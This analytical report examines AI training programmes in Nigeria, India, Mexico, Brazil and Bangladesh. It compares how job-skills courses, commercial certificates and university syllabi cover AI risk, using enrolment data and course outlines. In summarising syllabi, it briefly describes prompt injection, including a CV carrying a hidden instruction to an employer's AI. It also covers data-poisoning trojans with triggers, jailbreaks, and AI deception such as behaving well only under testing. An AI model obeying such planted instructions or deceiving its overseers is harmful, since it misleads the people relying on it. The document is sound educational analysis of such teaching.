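Nigeria's government sets out much of the case for job skills in an appeal for partners in its digital training programme, 3MTT (3 Million Technical Talent). According to the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Build Nigeria's Digital Future*, 70% of a population of more than 240 million is under 30, and 3.5 million young people enter the labour market every year. The ministry puts informal work, usually without a contract or benefits, at 92% of employment. For someone in that position, a skill that leads to a steady income is worth more than understanding how a future AI system might escape control.

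The courses could also benefit people who don't take them. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and IT, argues in his ministry's *YUVA AI for All a significant step towards democratising access* (2026) that small businesses in particular will become more productive if people can use AI in their daily work.

Supporters of teaching job skills first argue that AI courses could teach risk alongside those skills, just as medical students learn a drug's dangers together with its dose. An engineer who builds a loan-approval model can learn to test it for bias in the same week. In their view, that lesson is easier to remember than a separate lecture on fairness, and the engineer can act on it.

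The argument depends on graduates finding jobs and on the training covering the risks. The Nigerian ministry cites "global forecasts" of 170 million new technology jobs by 2030, but does not name the forecasts or account for jobs lost. In India, Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026) describes growing concern that AI will reduce the entry-level jobs in which young people usually start. India's skills ministry told parliament in August 2026 that it had not specifically assessed the demand for AI skills or the shortage of trained workers. Demand may well be high, but the government cannot yet show that it is training people for the jobs that exist.

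### India's public courses

The ministry's answer to parliament also included completion figures, which few programmes publish. They cover the AI job roles in PMKVY 4.0 (Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana), India's flagship short-term skills scheme, up to 30 June 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 53,449 | 100% |
| Trained | 39,104 | 73.2% |
| Assessed | 28,345 | 53.0% |
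| Certified | 25,466 | 47.6% |

About 90% of the people who took the assessment earned a certificate, so most of those without one dropped out or stalled before the assessment. Some may have been waiting for a course or an exam on the day of the count.

AI Data Quality Analyst had the most enrolments, at 15,469. Among the larger roles, its title is also the closest to work on risk, since bad data often makes a model unreliable or biased. But only 31.9% of these trainees had a certificate, compared with 62% of trainee machine learning engineers and 71.9% of trainee DevOps engineers, who release software and keep it running. If people learn about risk through competent work, the scheme is doing worst in the role where they would probably learn the most about it.

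India's biggest plans are for a much shorter course, YUVA AI for All (*yuva* means "youth" in Hindi), which is free, lasts a little over four hours and requires no technical background. The Ministry of Electronics & IT lists five topics: what AI is; the technology behind it; using it to learn, create, think and plan; AI ethics; and the future of AI. IndiaAI's *YUVA AI for ALL Course*, from the government mission that runs the course, lists six modules. If they are about the same length, ethics takes 40 to 50 minutes. The government planned versions in 11 Indian languages, which makes the course accessible to many people who could not follow the non-profits' English reading lists.

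IndiaAI promises that learners will master "the art of effective prompting" and will write smarter, learn faster and work better. National Skills Network's *YUVA AI for All explained* describes the course's prompting method, in which a learner gives the AI some context, a role, an action, a format and a tone. None of the five steps is to check whether the answer is true. The course may well cover this elsewhere, because its stated goal is to make every Indian "AI-aware, AI-capable, and AI-responsible". It presents responsible use together with national development, and because it lasts only four hours, it has little room for anything else.

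Official figures for the plan's size differ, and both are goals rather than counts of people who have finished. Vaishnaw hoped for 1 million learners within a year, while a paper from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, gives a target of 10 million.

Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, tests students on its own introductory AI course. Hindustan Times' *Uttar Pradesh govt's ‘AI for All’ course sees 50,000 students* (2026) reports that 50,000 people took the test and scored 70.41 on average. Without a similar test beforehand, nobody can tell how much they learned from the course.

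### Nigeria and Mexico

More than 1.8 million Nigerians had registered for 3MTT by November 2026, according to YNaija's *Federal Ministry Opens 3MTT Delivery Network, with N4 Billion in Partner Funding* (2026). The programme had trained 179,000 people since 2023, which is about one in ten registrants and 6% of its three-million target.

Its earlier totals are hard to reconcile. Godfrey (2026), in *1.8 million Nigerians in digital skills pipeline*, reports that the minister, Bosun Tijani, said in January 2026 that the first three cohorts had trained over 135,000 people. The ministry's appeal to partners puts the same cohorts at more than 160,000. It also advertises a 99.6% completion rate, but that rate is for about 60,000 assessments, not the courses.

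The programme's main AI training is DeepTech_Ready, which lasts six months. According to Igwe's *Upskilling 3MTT Fellows with DeepTech by Data Science Nigeria, supported by Google.org*, it consists of 12 weeks of learning, eight weeks on a project and four weeks of preparation for work. 3MTT's *Advance your skills in Data Science and AI* lists seven specialisations, including data architecture, computer vision and natural language processing. None has ethics, safety or risk in its title. A good computer vision teacher would probably still discuss cameras that misidentify people, but a student could not tell that from the list.

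Nigeria's technical colleges follow a similar principle. The National Board for Technical Education (NBTE) has a curriculum for AI, data science and machine learning in which each completed module should be usable "for employment purposes". Under that condition, a module on risk could easily cover finding errors in a model, but not human extinction.

Mexico's federal government works even more closely with technology companies. In November 2025, Gobierno de México's *Centro Público de Formación en Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) invited applications for 10,000 free places on 20 courses. The courses lasted 40 to 360 hours and covered AI, data analysis, cloud computing, cybersecurity and Java programming. The government reserved at least 40% of the places for women and offered certificates from companies, mentoring and contact with employers.

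No course title mentions ethics or the risks of AI. Cybersecurity, with 2,200 places, comes closest. People who can protect a hospital's computers will be useful if criminals use AI to attack those computers, but they may learn nothing about a diagnostic model that works badly for some patients. *Microsoft Azure Fundamentals AZ-900 / AI-900*, a separate invitation from the Agencia de Transformación Digital y Telecomunicaciones to study for Microsoft certificates, does use the word "ethical" to describe what students will learn to do.

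Gómez (2026), in *Apuestan por certificar al año a 25 mil en IA*, reported that the Mexican centre had enrolled almost 32,000 people by October 2026, of whom 20,000 were still active. Almomento's *Centro Público de Formación en IA reúne a estudiantes y empresas* (2026) puts the second intake at 23,000, so the 32,000 probably covers both intakes. The government wants to certify 25,000 people a year, but it will miss that goal in the first year unless many of the 12,000 inactive students had already earned certificates. José Antonio Peña Merino, who heads the digital agency in charge, hoped to reach the goal or come as close as possible.

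### Training that technology companies pay for

Microsoft aims to train 5 million people in Brazil, where its ConectAI programme offers more than 130 free learning paths. The listed subjects include Microsoft's office software, the history of AI, generative AI, prompt writing and Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Microsoft announced the goal together with a three-year investment of 14.7 billion reais in cloud and AI infrastructure. People trained on Microsoft's products will probably want to use them at work, so the courses also help create customers for that infrastructure.

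In January 2025 Microsoft offered Brazilian developers a free bootcamp on GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. IT Section's *Microsoft oferece treinamento gratuito sobre GitHub Copilot* (2025) quotes the organisers, who called an understanding of responsible AI "crucial" for building ethical and secure products. The bootcamp was part of a series that trained more than 150,000 people in Latin America in 2024. The bootcamp's lessons ranged from writing good prompts to automating repetitive tasks. Employers often give such tasks to junior programmers, so a course like this may help people who already have jobs while reducing the openings for those who don't.

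IBM made a similar agreement with Uttar Pradesh in June 2026. *UP Government Partners With IBM To Provide Free Professional AI Training* (Rana, 2026) describes free courses and career support for 150,000 young people through the state's skill centres.

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds DeepTech_Ready in Nigeria. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy credits Google with supporting AI and data science training for 20,000 young people and helping to design the curriculum. Google.org also pays to train lecturers in several African countries to teach a semester-long course. In AIMS South Africa's *An AI curriculum, taught by Africa's own lecturers*, one of the organisers describes the course as a localised version of a Google DeepMind curriculum, with a teaching toolkit from University College London. Ten Nigerian universities are taking part. allAfrica's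 *Nigeria* (2026) reports a grant of $1.1 million and a goal of more than 30,000 students, which would be less than $40 per student, far below the price of any residential fellowship.

Lecturers can add local examples and will still be at their universities when the grant ends, which is an advantage over a set of videos. But the core of the course comes from a company that builds some of the most capable AI systems. Such a company has good reason to teach careful use, because leaked patient records or false answers are bad for business, but less reason to teach students to recognize when a hospital should buy a competitor's product or no AI at all.

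### What commercial courses sell

Several of the Indian courses last longer than the word "bootcamp" suggests, but companies sell them in the same way. One is the *Executive Post Graduate Programme in Applied AI and Agentic AI*, offered by upGrad, an online education company, and IIIT Bangalore, a technology university. Students learn to build AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. upGrad lists six highlights of the programme, none of which concerns risk. They include 32 software tools, alumni status and a "production first" approach, in which students end every module by putting what they have built into use.

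upGrad's page lists only highlights, so a module could still cover risk. It should, because an agent that can send messages or delete files needs limits on its access, a record of its actions and a reliable way to stop it. These are ordinary engineering tasks, and a course on agents is probably the best place to teach risk as part of doing the job well. The page also features a case about tuning a multilingual chatbot for an Indian e-commerce company, which students could use to check whether the chatbot behaves as well in Hindi as in English.

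Risk is a small part of courses for managers. The Indian School of Business lists five things participants will learn in its *AI in Business* course, and the last combines ethical considerations with future trends. IIM Bangalore's *Certificate Programme in Artificial Intelligence for Managers* has eight courses. The eighth covers responsible AI alongside large language models, agents and a technique that lets models look things up in documents. If the courses are equal in length and the eighth divides its time equally among its four topics, responsible AI takes up about 3% of the programme.

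The *Artificial Intelligence Syllabus* from Wotmerstech, a small Nigerian company, is for a course in Abuja and Kaduna. It lists responsible AI last among its seven subjects, after reinforcement learning. In Mexico, *IA Generativa Multimodal en tu Trabajo*, a course from the private university ITAM, teaches professionals to use chatbots for emails, minutes, evaluations and other office work. It also covers bias, discrimination in generated text, transparency and accountability. An instructor could easily connect these topics with the exercises, for example by asking whether a chatbot writes a colder evaluation of an employee with an indigenous name.

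| Course | Advertised price and length | Where risk appears | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| upGrad, Applied AI and Agentic AI | Rs 125,000 "scholarship price"; over 240 hours | Not among the highlights | None visible |
| ISB, AI in Business | Rs 139,600 plus tax; 20 weeks | Part of one of five learning goals | Responsible use and compliance |
| IIM Bangalore, AI for Managers | Eight courses | Within the eighth course | Responsible use and compliance |
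| Wotmerstech, Artificial Intelligence | Price on request; 16 weeks full-time or 32 part-time | One of seven subjects | Responsible use and compliance |
| ITAM, generative AI at work | 21 hours | Bias, discrimination, transparency, accountability | Responsible use, with some rights |

None of these headings and highlights mentions alignment or loss of control. EmTech's *Temario*, the syllabus of a course for the Mexican state of Baja California, includes very advanced AI, but under the heading "the promise of artificial general intelligence". BlueDot's students would encounter the same idea in a discussion of possible catastrophes.

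The longer diplomas are expensive. RiseUpp's *Executive Diploma in Data Science & AI*, a reseller's page, lists a 12-month course from IIIT Bangalore at Rs 330,000. IIIT Bangalore's *Executive Diploma in Machine Learning and AI* advertises a similar diploma with monthly instalments from Rs 8,125. At that rate, paying Rs 330,000 would take more than three years, even without interest. Anyone who borrows that much has a strong reason to put salary first.

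### Paid certificates in responsible AI

IIT Madras' *Responsible AI-Tour* is a paid course on risk itself. The two-week certificate is for people who make high-level decisions in the AI industry, and it costs Rs 20,000 plus 18% tax. Balaraman Ravindran, who called for coordination among the new safety networks when the Global South network launched, teaches it with an adjunct professor from a law university in Hyderabad.

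The first week covers AI systems that have gone wrong. Students learn about problems that affect all machine learning, such as bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and poor performance on data unlike the training data. They then look at generative models, which can make false statements, leak data, copy protected work and produce deepfakes. The syllabus also includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. For instance, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the employer's AI to recommend them.

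In the second week, students learn to measure fairness, test systems against deliberate attacks, carry out audits and explain a model's decisions. One tool, LIME, makes many small changes to a single case and measures how the model's answer changes. For a rejected loan, it might show that the applicant's address mattered more than the repayment record. The legal part covers India's data protection act, its European counterpart and the EU's AI Act, among other rules.

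This is mostly engineering reliability and compliance, with some attention to misuse. The syllabus does not mention alignment or loss of control, but it covers a closely related problem. A model that fails on unfamiliar data has the same kind of problem as the *Atlas*'s delivery robot in a new building, and a teacher could move from that example to alignment in one more lesson.

IIT Madras' *Responsible AI* course covers a lot of material in only two weeks. The page for the October 2024 cohort describes recorded videos released on Fridays and live sessions on Saturdays. The grade combines assignments, quizzes and attendance at the live sessions. Participants who score 75% or more earn a certificate marked "Successfully completed", but those with only 25% also receive one, marked "Participated", so an employer would need to read the wording to tell them apart.

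With tax, the course costs Rs 23,600, or roughly $250. A data worker earning the $1.46 an hour reported in *Noema* would have to work full-time for about a month to make that much. The course is for managers, who are paid far more, but its price helps explain why managers can get two weeks of teaching on how AI fails while many of the people who prepare the data get no more than a four-hour introduction. Those who can't pay can look for a free course on NPTEL, India's public platform for university lectures.

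Job training can also start from rights if the job requires it. Centro Carbonell's *Diplomado Inteligencia Artificial y Derechos Humanos* (2026), a Mexican diploma, teaches people who work in institutions that protect human rights to recognise the risks of AI, assess its effects, and respond through ethics, law or their own institution. A Kenyan official who had taken a similar course might have asked early on whom the biometric identity scheme would exclude. The diploma is as much career training as a Java course is, so whether a job-focused syllabus covers rights depends on the job.

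### Employers, brands and the syllabus

3MTT has begun to give employers more influence over what people learn. From its fifth cohort, organisations that can prove they or their clients have vacancies may apply for money to train people for those posts. They submit their requirements, help choose the trainees and receive payment for verified results. The ministry has set aside about 4 billion naira for the fifth and sixth cohorts. Funders of the fifth include the European Union, Denmark and the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity.

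YNaija quotes Tijani as hoping that this will strengthen the connection between skills and jobs, and it should at least reduce the temptation to fill seats just to report a large total. The teaching of risk depends heavily on what employers request. A bank that has had trouble with a regulator may want someone who can test a loan model, while a start-up that needs a cheap chatbot quickly is unlikely to pay for another week on what the chatbot should refuse to answer.

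Technology companies gain as well. The ministry's appeal offers them the chance to "deploy platforms, tools, or certifications at national scale" and reach 1.87 million registered people. Mexico's centre works with 17 global companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle, and partner companies certify the students. A certificate from a well-known company may help a graduate from an unknown college get an interview. The graduate may also know that company's products well but have little basis for comparing them with others.

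Universities lend their names to courses too. upGrad's *Executive Diploma in Machine Learning & AI* describes becoming an IIIT Bangalore alumnus as prestigious. IIT Kharagpur advertises a graduation ceremony on the campus of India's first IIT for people who complete its AI engineering certificate. Schools and organisations can also add their own branding to certificates from the free government course, according to Oneindia's *India Launches Free AI Course YUVA AI for ALL*. People who choose a course for the name on the certificate may not read the syllabus closely, so a provider has little to gain from covering risk better than its competitors.

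Career promises also push courses toward job skills. An earlier upGrad brochure, IIIT Bangalore's *Executive PG Programme in Machine Learning & Artificial Intelligence*, introduced an elective on generative AI by inviting students to become a "10x" engineer, industry slang for one who is ten times as productive as an ordinary engineer. The elective covered chatbots, image creators and tools that recommend content. All three can cause familiar harms that a lesson on risk could cover, from bad medical advice to fake sexual images.

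### Whether the training leads to jobs

The main argument for putting skills first is that the training helps people find better work, but there is little proof of this. Tijani told reporters in January 2026 that the first three cohorts of 3MTT had created 15,000 job opportunities, or one for every nine people trained. An "opportunity" may not be a job that anyone took, and some of the people trained would have found work anyway.

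A high employment rate, such as a commercial bootcamp might advertise, does not show that the training helped people find work. Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper (2024), in *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs*, found that two federally funded American job-training programmes had no effect on employment or earnings. In the third year after joining, about 76% of participants had a job at some point, compared with about 80% of the control group, and people in both groups earned around $22,000 on average.

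Training may make a bigger difference in Kano or Lucknow than in the United States, which has many other routes into work, or a smaller one if there are few technology firms nearby. Nigeria and India most need to copy the evaluation method. 3MTT's payments for verified results will confirm that people got jobs, but not that the training caused it. Employers who help choose the trainees will pick strong candidates, and a firm with a real vacancy would have hired someone anyway. 3MTT has had ten times as many registrations as training places so far, so it could offer some places by lottery and later compare the winners with the losers.

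Employer names on a sales page are even weaker evidence. upGrad advertises a network of IIIT Bangalore alumni at Amazon, HSBC, Microsoft and other companies. Many people who take an executive course already have good jobs, so some of these alumni may have worked there before they enrolled.

The evidence on whether people learn about risk is not much better. *Diseño y evaluación de un programa formativo en inteligencia artificial* (2026) evaluates a Mexican diploma that teaches AI from an ethical and humanistic perspective. The 23 graduates who answered a survey at the end rated their learning highly, especially their understanding of AI's effects on society, and were keen to share what they had learned. But nobody compared them with similar people who had not taken the diploma, and a course with this emphasis probably attracts people who already care about the subject.

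### The providers' best reply

Providers can fairly say that they teach what adults have asked for. People who enrol in a machine learning course to support a family have not asked to study the future of humanity, and a public programme that ignored their needs would deserve to lose its funding. People without a job in the industry can also do little to make AI safer, whereas a junior engineer can at least refuse to release a model that fails its tests, or complain when a manager skips them.

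Scale is an even better argument. 3MTT has trained almost 18 times as many people as BlueDot has alumni worldwide. If it added one hour on how AI systems fail, it would reach more Nigerians than all the local safety fellowships are ever likely to. India's four-hour course could do the same for millions, in languages that most safety organisations do not use. Most of those learners would otherwise have had no teaching on ethics, so even the 45 minutes that critics see as a token effort is an improvement.

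The weakest part of the reply is the claim that developers learn about risk by doing competent work. They surely learn some of it that way, since a developer whose chatbot keeps inventing prices will soon find out about false answers. But a developer may never hear from the borrower whom a model wrongly rejected, and may not notice a security hole until somebody exploits it. Developers have to look for failures like these, and they need to be taught how.

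The projects in these courses offer an easy way to do that. DeepTech_Ready sets aside eight weeks for a project, IIT Kharagpur's certificate includes six projects and a final one, and every Wotmerstech student builds a complete application. Teachers could require a short report with each project on who might be harmed, what the student tested, which tests failed and who can switch the system off, and grade it along with the code. Employers would probably not object, and some would ask to see the reports.

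Students would learn about engineering reliability and some questions of fairness from such a report, but not everything the non-profit courses cover. A student can test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, but a class project cannot show how a far more capable system would behave if people tried to shut it down. Providers who want to cover that would have to add reading and discussion, and few employers are likely to request it.

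## What university students are taught

The case for each view of teaching depends partly on what universities already cover. A fellowship on catastrophic risk adds more if ordinary degrees never mention the subject, as does a course on rights if engineers never hear about the people their systems affect. Degree syllabi are the largest body of evidence on what universities cover, and most of the detailed ones below are Indian.

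Syllabi show which topics a university plans to teach and sometimes how it examines them, but there is very little evidence about what students understand. A listed topic may take up two lectures or only a few minutes, and the exam may leave it out. A student who answers an exam question correctly may have memorised the answer without understanding it.

### India's free course on responsible and safe AI

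*Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar, 2024) is a 12-week course of free lectures that ran on India's public platform NPTEL from July to October 2024. It is in English and carries three credits. Anyone can join, though some earlier study of machine learning helps. Kumaraguru works at IIIT Hyderabad and the other two at IIT Madras, where Ravindran also teaches the paid two-week certificate.

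The 2024 run had 11,880 people enrolled, about as many as BlueDot has alumni from all its courses. Enrolling is free and carries no obligation. Of those enrolled, 5,114 (43%) registered for the exam, which costs Rs 1,000 and is supervised in person. That share is high for NPTEL, which reported about 31.3 million enrolments and 5.36 million exam registrations (17%) across all its courses by April 2025. Many of the 5,114 probably needed the exam for credit towards a degree.

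Enrolment figures alone can be very misleading. Mathew's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Management*, another NPTEL course, had 10,203 people enrolled in early 2026 and only 271 registered for the exam, though registration may still have been open.

The course outline groups the weeks in pairs. The framings in this table are a judgement from the headings, since the same heading can produce very different lectures:

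| Weeks | Main topics | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Recent progress in AI; toxicity and bias; misuse and "rogue AGI"; principles of responsible AI; attacks on models | Catastrophic risk, engineering reliability and responsible use together |
| 3–4 | Poisoned training data; explaining decisions; interpretability; editing models | Engineering reliability, with some catastrophic risk |
| 5–6 | Privacy and fairness | Rights and justice, or engineering reliability |
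| 7–8 | Measuring bias; audits; Indian, European and US rules; AGI; power-seeking and deception | Responsible use and compliance, then catastrophic risk |
| 9–10 | AI in law, health care and education; policy | Responsible use and compliance |
| 11–12 | Panels, a fireside chat and a recorded discussion of papers | Depends on the guests |

In the first two weeks, students cover both "imminent" and "long-term" risks. One example is a Go program that can beat the best human players but loses to strange moves designed to confuse it. A lecturer could use it to make the engineering point that high average performance can hide a serious weakness, or to ask whether a much more powerful system would have similar weaknesses.

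Weeks 3 and 4 are the most technical. Students learn about trojans, which an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. A model with a trojan behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Students then study ways to look inside a model and change what it has learned. The outline also includes critiques of transparency as a route to safety, so students should hear some doubts about these methods.

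Weeks 5 and 6 are the hardest to classify because the outline gives only a single heading for both, "Privacy & Fairness in AI". An engineering lecture might compare a loan model's error rates for two castes, while a lecture on rights might cover why the bank had information about caste at all and what a rejected borrower could do about the decision.

Weeks 7 and 8 cover the widest range of topics. Students begin with tools for measuring bias and explaining decisions, then study India's data protection act, its European counterpart, the EU's AI Act, informed consent and the future of work. They then move on to AGI, when it might arrive, and instrumental convergence (why systems with different goals might all seek power). The outline also lists deception under this heading. For example, a system might behave well only while people are testing it.

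If the lines listed under each fortnight of the outline got equal time, AGI, rogue systems and power-seeking would take up about one and a third of the 12 weeks. The Delhi reading group spent much longer on such questions, which filled most of its seven weeks. Hardly anything in the outline presents AI as a matter of national development.

The course is good evidence that one syllabus can include both present harms and catastrophic risk, though with less depth on each. Its recorded lectures can, however, go out of date. The 2024 outline includes a "US presidential declaration", presumably Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

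The certificate is weaker evidence of what students learned. The best eight of 12 assignments make up 25% of the final score, and the exam makes up 75%. Students need 40% in each part, so they could skip four weeks of assignments, get more than half of the exam wrong and still pass. If the exam follows the outline's proportions, a student could earn the certificate without answering any question about AGI correctly.

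The course ran again a year later, from July to October 2025, according to a certificate from NPTEL's *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (2025). The certificate includes an unlabelled number, 5335, which could be the total who earned a certificate or a serial number. The certificate does not show how many enrolled, and it is unclear whether the course ran in 2026.

Law students have a separate option in *Artificial Intelligence, Law and Justice*, an eight-week NPTEL course. NALSAR, a law university in Hyderabad, lists it in *NPTEL Online Certification Courses*, and NPTEL scheduled it again for July 2026.

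### How a college offers the course

A college that has nobody to teach interpretability can give students credit for taking an online course that covers it. The Siddaganga Institute of Technology (SIT) in Tumakuru, in the southern state of Karnataka, does this. Under SIT's *Scheme of Teaching and Examination (2022 Scheme)*, students on the degree in computer science with AI and machine learning take a professional elective online in their eighth and last semester. *Responsible and Safe AI Systems* is one of ten NPTEL courses that the college suggests. *Scheme and Syllabus VII to VIII Sem AIDS* (2026) has the same list for the degree in AI and data science.

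The safety elective is worth three of the semester's 16 credits. Another ten are for an internship of 14 to 20 weeks, so students may well watch the lectures in the evening after work. The list of electives also includes *Large Language Models* and *Ethical Hacking*, which sound more useful for finding a job. The college does not say how many students choose the safety course, and it is possible that none do.

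SIT also has more control over its courses than most colleges. It belongs to a large state university but is autonomous, which in India means it can set its own syllabus and exams. An ordinary affiliated college would need its parent university to list the course.

Students at SIT can also study risk in two seventh-semester courses. *Explainable and Responsible AI* is one of five electives that the department teaches itself, alongside courses on AI agents and blockchain. The other is a compulsory course on generative AI and prompt engineering. Artificial general intelligence is one of 23 headings in a nine-hour unit of that course, and would get a little over 20 minutes if the lecturer divided the time equally. The unit also covers military uses, economic consequences and how to build a chatbot. The course ends with ethical considerations in prompt writing.

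This syllabus includes the term "artificial general intelligence" in a compulsory course, so every graduate has studied it, but only minimally. A researcher who relied on a keyword search could therefore overstate how much students are taught about it.

### A standard elective and a specialist course

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, with the course code PECST752, is closer to what many engineering students mean by the subject. The syllabus comes from an unofficial site for students in Kerala, in southern India, and does not name the university. It sets out 36 hours of teaching in the seventh semester:

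- Seven hours on bias, including how to correct it before, during or after training.
- Ten hours on explaining a model's decisions, with LIME and a similar tool, SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.
- Ten hours on ethics, privacy and security.
- Nine hours on future trends and on case studies such as medical diagnosis and recommendation systems.

The course mainly covers engineering reliability and responsible use, although its material on bias could lead to a discussion of rights. The syllabus does not mention any specific laws, alignment, AGI or loss of control.

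Differential privacy, one of the syllabus's more mathematical topics, shows how much more it takes to understand a topic than to list it. Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV without revealing whether any particular person does. It can add a random number to the true count. The Laplace mechanism, which the syllabus lists, draws that number from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and a spread of Δ/ε. Δ is the most that one patient can change the answer, which is 1 for a count, and ε sets how much privacy the clinic is willing to give up. With ε = 0.5, the spread is 2, and the published figure will be within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time. A smaller ε protects patients better but makes the figure less accurate.

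The final exam has eight three-mark questions and four nine-mark questions. A short question could ask for the formula and a long one for the calculation, but neither would show whether a student could advise a village clinic with four HIV patients, where noise of that size would make the count nearly useless.

The syllabus's goals are not much higher than this. It rates five learning outcomes on a six-level scale from remembering to creating. Three are at the second level, understanding, and two are at the third, applying, although the descriptions of those two begin with "comprehend" and "understand". No outcome requires students to analyse or evaluate.

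The SafeGen course at IIT Kharagpur has almost the opposite content. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists three hours of class a week, starting on 5 January. Students begin with how language models work and how developers train them to follow human preferences. They then cover jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, and several methods of changing a model's behaviour. One is machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge. Another uses task vectors, which record how extra training changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers add or subtract these changes to strengthen or weaken what the model learned.

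The later topics include interpretability, scalable oversight and "superalignment", the problem of controlling systems more capable than the people supervising them. The last heading also includes the "AI alignment paradox", the worry that a model that can clearly identify good behaviour is easier for an attacker to make behave badly. No other Indian degree course in this section covers alignment in as much depth.

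SafeGen's course description mentions norms and policies, but its list of topics doesn't include law, policy or who is harmed. A student could finish the course knowing how to edit the information encoded in a model without having considered who should decide on those edits.

| | NPTEL course, 2024 | Kerala elective | SafeGen, IIT Kharagpur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and privacy | Two weeks, plus tools | Much of the course | Not listed |
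| Law | Indian, European and US | None listed | None listed |
| Alignment and loss of control | A little over a week | None listed | Much of the course |
| Looking inside a model | Yes | Tools for explaining decisions | Yes |
| Marks | 75% exam, 25% assignments | 60% final exam, 40% coursework, tests and attendance | 60% exams, 25% programming, 15% attendance |

SafeGen's webpage also lists release dates for two programming assignments and shows that the lecturers moved the first deadline from 20 February to 3 March, which makes it better evidence of actual teaching than an official syllabus. Programming assignments are harder to pass on memory alone. But the course takes place at one of the country's most selective universities, and Mittal and colleagues' count of Indian syllabi suggests that even the Kerala elective is unusual.

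### Bangladesh and the slow syllabus

Sultana and colleagues found much less in Bangladesh. They reviewed university programmes using syllabi, announcements and lecturers' research profiles. They chose well-known programmes, partly because those programmes taught AI, so a typical Bangladeshi college probably covers the subject less. They also interviewed 25 students, nine lecturers and 25 people working in industry.

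The students and lecturers came from five programmes at four universities, which the team compared with leading programmes abroad. The comparison used a UNESCO framework for what students should know about AI:

| Programme | Dedicated AI ethics course | Attention to AI's effects on people |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, computer science | None | Little |
| University of Dhaka, computer science | None | Rare, mostly technical |
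| University of Dhaka, Institute of Information Technology | None | None |
| North South University, computer science | None | Minimal |
| BRAC University, computer science | None | Informal mentions |

The table alone does not show that students hear nothing about fairness, because a lecturer can discuss it in a machine learning class without a dedicated course. The interviews make it more likely that students hear nothing. One student reported having "never been taught about data privacy or fairness in any AI course".

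According to a senior manager, a new graduate built a model to score essays for a government project, using real students' data without their consent. The model put rural students at a disadvantage and leaked personal information, and the company lost a major contract. This is one manager's account of an employee's failure, but a single class on consent and testing might have prevented much of the damage.

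Many students also get little practice. One student could derive by hand the method for training neural networks but had never trained one. Public universities lack suitable computers, and lecturers said that older departments such as physics often get priority for funding and space. A course like SafeGen would be hard to teach without such computers, but students can test an existing chatbot in Bangla with little more than a phone.

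One lecturer said that syllabi change slowly because any revision needs approval from the university's academic board and from the University Grants Commission, the national regulator. This can take months or even years, and by then the new material is often out of date. Sultana and colleagues add that lecturers receive no regular training in AI, timetables are already full, and employers do not ask for ethics, all of which make it easier to keep the old syllabus. One engineer complained that student projects still revolve around chess programs.

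The researchers suggest short units on fairness, privacy and accountability that lecturers could add to existing courses without waiting for a full revision. SIT's list of online electives is another way to avoid that wait. If a regulator approved an open slot for online courses, a department could presumably replace an outdated course on the list without revising the whole degree. Students could still miss the material under either method, because a lecturer can leave out an optional unit and a student can choose another elective.

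### Africa, Latin America and the rest of South Asia

The African evidence is less direct. Neither Aryee and colleagues' survey nor Awuor's Kenyan study can show how many degrees cover AI risk.

The Open University of Kenya describes a certificate course in responsible AI that covers fairness, privacy and "AI safety". Students use LIME and SHAP, as in Kerala, along with a fairness toolkit from IBM, and learn about prompt writing and copyright. "AI safety" is listed between privacy techniques and ethical decision-making, so it may well mean reliability. The overlap with Kerala suggests that universities in different countries can easily adopt the standard content of a responsible AI course, perhaps because the tools are free and come with ready-made exercises. But this is a certificate, and students on Kenyan computer science degrees may study something quite different. Cape Town's planned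 honours courses would be a better comparison once the university publishes their syllabi.

The Chilean review by Arriagada Bruneau and Arias is the closest Latin American equivalent to the Indian count. It covers applied ethics, and its evidence ends a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether Chilean students now hear about alignment. It also does not cover Brazil or Mexico, which have far more students.

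None of these studies covers Pakistan, Sri Lanka or Nepal. Degrees there may not resemble those in Bangladesh, since even neighbouring countries can differ. Indian colleges, for example, have the option of a free course that the Bangladeshi programmes do not appear to use. A count like the one by Mittal and colleagues, using the same definition of substantive content in each country, would be much more informative than extrapolating from Bangladesh.

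### Whether students understand what they study

In *The World of AI*, Siddharth, Prince and colleagues (2025) made a rare attempt to measure what students learned. They taught 168 first-year engineering students for 14 weeks at Plaksha University, a private university in Mohali, northern India. Lecturers from engineering and the humanities taught the course together, covering AI's effects on the environment, jobs and society (mainly bias and privacy).

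Average scores rose on all five measures. On a ten-point scale, the average for responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5, and the average for the ability to propose a corrective AI solution rose from 5.0 to 9.0. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because they came from different tests. Students took the first test, a survey, alone, and a language model graded the open answers. The second was a group presentation that students prepared for a term and an outside evaluator graded. In a group presentation, a confident speaker could raise the score of a classmate who had learned little.

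Students who shared a presentation presumably shared a score, so the 168 results are not independent, and the very strong statistical significance the team reports is overstated. The study also had no control group. The team describes the course as required in one place and as an elective in another, which matters because students who choose such a course may already be interested in the subject. The students probably learned something, but the study cannot show how much.

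Interviews with Indian students give a more worrying picture of what a good mark means. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (Goutham and Gu, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 current students and ten recent graduates in September and October 2026. Most had studied in Chennai, and their programmes ranged from computer science to civil engineering. The interviews covered how students use AI, not what they had learned about its risks, but the answers matter for any subject with a written exam.

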